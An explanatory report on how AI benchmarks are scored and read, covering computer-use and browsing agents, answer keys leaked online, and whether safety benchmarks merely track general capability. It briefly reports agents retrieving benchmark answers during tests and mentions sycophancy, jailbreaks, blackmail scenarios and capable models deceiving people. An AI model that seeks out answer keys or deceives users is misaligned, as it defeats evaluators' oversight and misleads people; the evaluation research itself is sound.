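OSWorld tests how well agents use a whole computer, including the browser. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts 369 tasks across Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that a script then checks the computer's final state to determine whether the agent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a checked version of OSWorld, but the median task takes a person only about two minutes.

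*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges on a bank website and an old report containing the employee's details. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. The email service and the bank are among 31 websites that the researchers run, so the tasks test how well an agent uses websites without depending on live ones.

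### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The full-completion score is the share of tasks an agent finishes with everything correct. The partial-credit score is the average share of points it earns, based on about 27 checks per task. The table shows some results from June 2026. In some runs, the agent could take several actions before seeing the screen again.

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial credit |
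|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |

No formula converts one score into the other. An agent that completes one task in five and does nothing on the rest scores 20% on both measures, while an agent that does half of every task scores 0% for full completion and 50% for partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 falls between these cases. Its two scores imply that it earned about 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete.

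Models can rank differently on partial credit and full completion. GPT-5.5 earns slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. Letting Opus 4.7 take several actions per step raised its full-completion score by about four points but left its partial credit almost unchanged.

The 83.5% on the original OSWorld is therefore best compared with the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, because both count only complete successes. Comparing it with the 54.8%, which includes partial credit, would make the new tasks look much easier than they are. Full completion is also closer to what most users care about, since an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worthless even if every other field is correct. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress among agents that rarely finish a task.

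Scores also depend on the tools an agent has. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both scores for an agent that can type commands directly into the operating system, whereas most of the official runs used only the mouse and keyboard. Its results therefore come from a different setup, even when the scoring is the same.

### What access adds

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares the same models with and without tools on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar comparison for xAI's Grok 4 and tests Alibaba's research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on 149 HLE questions related to medicine.

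| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | One correct answer in four attempts |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | One correct answer in four attempts |
| HLE | Seed 2.0 | 50.2% | 58.2% | One correct answer in four attempts |
| HLE | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | Standard scoring |
| HLE, 149 questions | Tongyi DeepResearch | 15.4% | 24.8% | Standard scoring |

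Allowing four attempts raises the scores, so comparing scores within a row is more informative than comparing them between rows. The *LiveBrowseComp* agents could also run Python code, which may account for part of the gain on HLE, where some questions require calculation.

The gains from internet access range from 8 to 49 points, depending on how much the model already knows and whether the missing information is online. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many BrowseComp questions as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but with tools it was only about three points ahead.

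Internet access makes almost no difference on some tests. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity. Search barely changed any agent's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but it roughly tripled the best-known research agent's score on HLE.

### Access or skill

When a model scores higher with search turned on, the gain could come from the search engine or from the model's skill in using it. Wang and colleagues report results for Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent Alibaba made by training a Qwen model to do research. On the 149 HLE questions, the original model scored 12.8% without search, and the research-trained model scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. The comparison doesn't include the original model with search, so it can't show how much of the gain from 15.4% to 24.8% required the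 research training.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated the two more cleanly. It used 830 BrowseComp questions and replaced the internet with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Every model searched this collection with either a basic search tool that matches words or a better one that also matches meaning.

| Model | Basic search tool | Better search tool | Searches per question with the better tool |
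|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Scores depend on both the quality of the search tool and the model's skill. Giving GPT-4.1 a better tool raised its score by 21 points, and GPT-5 scored 35 points higher than GPT-4.1 with that same tool. The weakest model in the table searched less than once per question on average, even though it was prompted to use the tool.

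Chen and colleagues then gave two of the models all the documents they needed, so they didn't have to search. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%. The gap shrank from 25 points to 10, which means that much of GPT-4.1's advantage came from finding the documents rather than understanding them.

Persistence is part of this skill. One of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B, scored 13.4% with the better tool at its lowest reasoning effort and 34.6% at its highest. At the highest effort, it made about 24 searches per question instead of two, with the same weights and access.

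A model can also search well because it has already guessed the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* found that more than half of agents' search queries began with information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had read. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answers, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones, the average score of six models fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% they had scored without tools.

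The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. The misleading documents may also have led some agents to abandon correct answers, and other agents may have withheld a guess they couldn't confirm. Withholding an unconfirmed guess earns no points in a test, but many users would prefer that agents do so.

To reduce the advantage of prior knowledge, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published within the previous 90 days. All eleven models tested scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem harder in themselves, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. The lower scores are therefore probably a better measure of how well the models find information they don't already have.

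### Finding the answers online

An agent with internet access may find the answer key to a public benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from contamination of training data, because it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The same can happen in tests based on real events. An agent asked to fix an old software bug, for example, may find the original repair online.

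Han and colleagues found that for about 3% of HLE questions, Perplexity's agents retrieved copies of the benchmark that included the answers. The copies were on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The affected questions might have been easier than the rest, so the researchers blocked the site and retested the agents on the same questions. Accuracy on the affected questions across the three benchmarks they studied fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, leaks on 3% of questions raise the total score by only about half a point, which is still enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

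Wang and colleagues looked for three kinds of leak in six medical benchmarks:

- Search results may point to a page that hosts the benchmark.
- A page may contain the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- A page may contain both the question and the answer.

Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. Wang and colleagues report that leaks can raise scores by up to 4%, a figure that seems to come from the 149 HLE questions. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its search results showed no sign of the benchmark. But the researchers detected leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions excluded from the second score happened to be easier.

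Leaks were much more common in an older benchmark of Indian medical entrance exams, where the agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions online. Excluding those questions lowers its score from 87.3% to about 84.9%. The effect is small because the agent could answer most of them anyway. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

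Anthropic found that correcting for leaked answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores by about a quarter of a point. The measured effects have usually been small so far, although detection methods miss some leaks. The effect could be much larger on a difficult benchmark whose answers are widely available, because the agent would otherwise get most of the questions wrong.

Testers have several remedies, each with its own weakness:

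- They can replace the internet with a fixed document collection, as Chen and colleagues did. *CORE* (2026) uses newer versions of BrowseComp that search a copy of Wikipedia or a collection of 553 million web documents. Everyone gets the same access, but the test no longer covers the live web. Nor does it stop models from answering from memory.
- They can block sites that host the answers, but they have to know which ones. Han and colleagues also tried excluding pages published after each benchmark. This lowered scores on HLE and on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, which may mean that other sites leak answers or that newer pages contain useful information.
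- They can keep the answers private, as GAIA's creators did for 300 of its 466 questions. This works only as long as nobody else publishes them.
- They can keep writing new questions, as the *LiveBrowseComp* team proposes, but this takes a lot of work and makes it harder to compare results from different years.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources isn't enough alone to keep it from finding leaked answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as medical papers. The agent found no leaked answers to the 100 medical exam questions, but it did find them for 78% of the questions tested from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from those papers.

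### Internet use as an indicator

Scores for internet use correlate with scores on at least one broader test. Across the eleven models in *LiveBrowseComp*, the published results give a rank correlation of about 0.9 between scores on the new questions and scores on HLE. BrowseComp predicted the models' order on the new questions less well, with a reported rank correlation of 0.74. But the models had tools when they took HLE, so part of the agreement may come from both tests using the same search skills. Eleven models are too few to settle whether the relationship holds for other systems.

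Some evidence suggests that research training transfers to tasks without search. With search switched off, Tongyi DeepResearch still beat the original Qwen model on all six medical benchmarks, by about two to seven points. The training may have improved its reasoning in ways that help without a browser. But it may also have included new medical knowledge or practice with exam questions, and the comparison can't rule this out.

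A simple program can use the internet reliably without being generally capable. For example, it can check the price of a flight every morning for years and send an email when the price falls, but it can't explain why the price changed. Conversely, a strong model without an internet connection can reason about a contract or write a program, but it can't find out whether a train is running late.

Internet access makes any competent model useful for more tasks. It raised Grok 4's score on HLE by 13 points, a gain that could be mistaken for a better model on a chart that mixed scores with and without access. The score without access better reflects what the model knows and can work out, while the score with access better reflects what someone could do with it online. To compare the skill of two models, testers should give both the same search tools, documents and limit on searches.

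## Separating safety progress from general progress

A model's safety scores can improve because the model has become more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed general capabilities to help researchers notice when this happens. Suppose a team reports that its method makes a chatbot repeat fewer popular myths. The method may have made the chatbot more honest, or only taught it more facts.

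### The argument for measuring both

Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument has three steps:

1. Greater general capability can make an AI system safer or more dangerous.
2. Many measures of safety rise along with general capability.
3. Safety researchers should therefore show that their methods improve safety by more than general progress would have done.

One of their examples for step 1 is a system that plans further ahead. It may act more prudently and avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also achieve harder goals, including harmful ones. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but might also be better at deceiving people.

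In support of step 2, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that training on large amounts of general data makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of safety. Safety work can also improve general capabilities. Developers may train a model on people's preferences to make it respect human values, but people prefer smarter assistants, so the training also makes the model smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration, which means having the right degree of confidence. Because accuracy is a general capability, they advise researchers who work on truthfulness to concentrate on the other two.

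To illustrate step 3, suppose that among existing models, a safety score rises by 5 points for every 10 points of accuracy. Three teams start with a model that has 70% accuracy and a safety score of 70.

| Team | New accuracy | New safety score | Safety score expected at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75 | 75 |
| B | 70% | 75 | 70 |
| C | 80% | 80 | 75 |

Team A's model is no safer than its accuracy would predict. Team B's and team C's models both score 5 points above the prediction, which improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the balance between safety and capabilities. They would prefer team B's method as a precaution, because team C's has a capabilities externality with an uncertain effect on overall safety.

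This conclusion depends on step 1. If greater capability always made systems safer, team A's work would be safety progress too. Even then, a safety researcher would add little by joining that work, because many people already work on making models more capable.

### Anomaly detection on ImageNet

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's ImageNet data, more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies. The usual detection score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unusual image as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%.

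If the trend held up to 100% accuracy, the detection score would reach only about 88%, so a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still get about one comparison in eight wrong. Researchers would need methods that improve detection directly, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot shows that detection can improve without much increase in accuracy. Anomaly detection is therefore like team B's method, although this example can't show whether the same is true of other safety properties.

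### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They took the general capabilities score that they had calculated for each chat model and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

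Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%, but that figure doesn't mean that capability accounts for 80% of safety.

The paper treats correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table shows some results for chat models.

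| Safety property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
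| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rather than with the capabilities score. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The proportion depends partly on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, which had a 77.7% correlation with capability, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. But GPQA is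 a science test, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising.

The negative results also need separate interpretations. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon and counts wrong answers as safer, so a model that knows more will almost inevitably do worse. The sycophancy result is more informative because the definition of sycophancy doesn't require more capable models to agree with users more often.

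Scores on similar benchmarks can correlate with general capabilities in opposite directions. BBQ, a test of bias, has one set of questions where the text doesn't contain the answer and another, closer to a reading test, where it does. The correlation was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the second set as evidence of safety.

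Calibration depends just as much on the choice of measure. For yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer is right, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). It has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

If a model always states the same confidence, c, and is right with probability p, its Brier score is the calibration error, (p − c)², plus the refinement, p(1 − p). Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has perfect calibration, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 80% confidence has worse calibration but a better Brier score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the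 RMS error, which leaves out refinement. The RMS error can also correlate with accuracy, as it did at 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

The 40% line is a convention, and the sample is too small to classify cases close to it. Even if all 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%, but eight of them came from one series, Qwen1.5. The difference between ETHICS and sycophancy is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 33% and 46% could easily be.

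### Results for newer models

Ren and colleagues tested open models from 2024 or earlier. Several later studies compare capability with safety in newer models, but none covers as wide a range of safety benchmarks.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a repeat. It measures capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores, first for about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 and then for about 40, including the original ones.

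| Outcome | Original models | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks as an agent | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

More capable models were better at the retail tasks, but capability was a poor guide to whether they behaved safely. The changes between the two samples could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on their developer, so training choices may matter more than capability.

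*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating but was much safer. The study used the rating to measure general capability, which supports Ren and colleagues' objection to using it to measure safety.

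Comparing models from the same company controls for some of the differences between developers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, scores 15 models on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

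In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the commercial models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The filters protect users, but a correlation based on those scores would partly reflect the filters rather than the models.

These studies support Ren and colleagues' claim that greater capability doesn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour, but they don't show whether half of today's safety benchmarks still correlate with capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general progress alone would predict.

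### Objections and replies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the findings on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter shash42 objected that the correlations describe past models rather than the benchmarks. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers also did more safety work on them. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could become positive.

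In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations don't show causes and may change, but defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist. He suggested comparing models trained in similar ways. The published results support this advice, since the correlation for resisting human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% among base models but −31.4% among chat models.

Wang and colleagues give an even clearer example of how small samples can mislead. They tested how well models recognise harmless records of agents' behaviour. The correlation between these scores and MMLU scores was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for twenty. Researchers should therefore list the models behind a benchmark's correlation and recalculate it as new models appear.

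Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about the slope, or how much a safety score rises with capability. If the weakest model scores 90.0% and the strongest 90.5%, with the others in order between them, the correlation is perfect, but no company could present a half-point gain as a breakthrough. In reply, adamk agreed that the spread of scores also matters.

A different objection is that a link between safety and capability may be a good thing. If every more capable model were automatically more honest, people would have less to worry about. Ren and colleagues agree, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says the ideal is training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. The post argues only that researchers should spend their effort on problems that general progress won't solve. *The Sweet Lesson* goes further and argues that safety methods should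 improve with more computing power. One example is a debate between AI assistants that gives people more confidence in the answer the longer it runs.

This ideal conflicts somewhat with the correlation test. If safety researchers invent a training method that makes honesty rise with capability, and every developer adopts it, honesty benchmarks will correlate with capability and the researchers' success will look like safetywashing. To avoid this mistake, testers can compare models of equal capability trained with and without the method. A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark misses the difficult cases. For example, people may prefer a capable model's answers on MT-Bench, but their preference doesn't show how the model would behave if it had a reason to deceive them.

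Some researchers object that they have to help build very capable models because they can't study certain safety problems without them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to develop the capabilities and then use them. The reply is convincing for work that can be done with an existing model, but weaker for experiments that involve retraining a leading model, which outsiders usually can't do without the developer's help.

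The last objection is that the list of general capabilities covers almost any useful work. It includes efficiency, helpfulness and optimisation, so halving the cost of monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour could count as advancing general capabilities. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage researchers to make safety features cheaper, because developers are then more likely to use them. They reply that researchers should weigh the effects on safety and capability instead of ruling out any work that improves both.

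That answer works only if researchers can measure both effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely use the term "safety-capabilities ratio", but dividing one gain by the other can rank a small safety gain above a large one. A method that adds 20 points of safety and 1 point of capability has a ratio of 20, while one that adds 1 point of safety and 0.01 points of capability has a ratio of 100. Comparing each result with the trend, as in the example of the three teams, avoids this problem.

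### General capability as a trigger for closer testing

General capability can also tell a developer when to look for dangerous abilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are behind the leading ones. Such a company would start with cheap tests and move to more thorough ones if a model failed to meet any of three conditions:

- It scores below a General Capability Threshold on every benchmark in a set that might cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
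- It scores below separate Pre-Hazard Thresholds on cheap tests related to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
- Its developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

One high score is enough to trigger closer testing. If the limits were 80% for general knowledge and 70% for mathematics, a model that scored 60% and 72% would cross the general threshold. The company would then notify its chief executive and an outside auditor, and test whether the model had hazardous capabilities. It would repeat these tests at least every six months, and on any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. If it couldn't rule out a hazardous capability, it would have to put the required protections in place or stop development and deployment until it had.

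The WMDP results help explain why this could work. General capability rises so closely with knowledge useful for weapons that a low general score is some evidence that a model lacks such knowledge. This correlation makes a benchmark unsuitable for demonstrating safety progress, but it can make general capability useful as an early warning. A specialised model could still be dangerous despite a low general score, which is why METR includes the other two conditions. METR also tells companies testing agents to try several harnesses and check the transcripts for simple failures, so that they don't underestimate a model.

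METR's draft is a template with the threshold scores left blank for companies to fill in, so it isn't evidence that any company's current policy uses general capability as a trigger. As a first check, METR's thresholds could also catch a model that became capable with unusually little compute, which the training-compute test in the European Commission's guidelines might miss.
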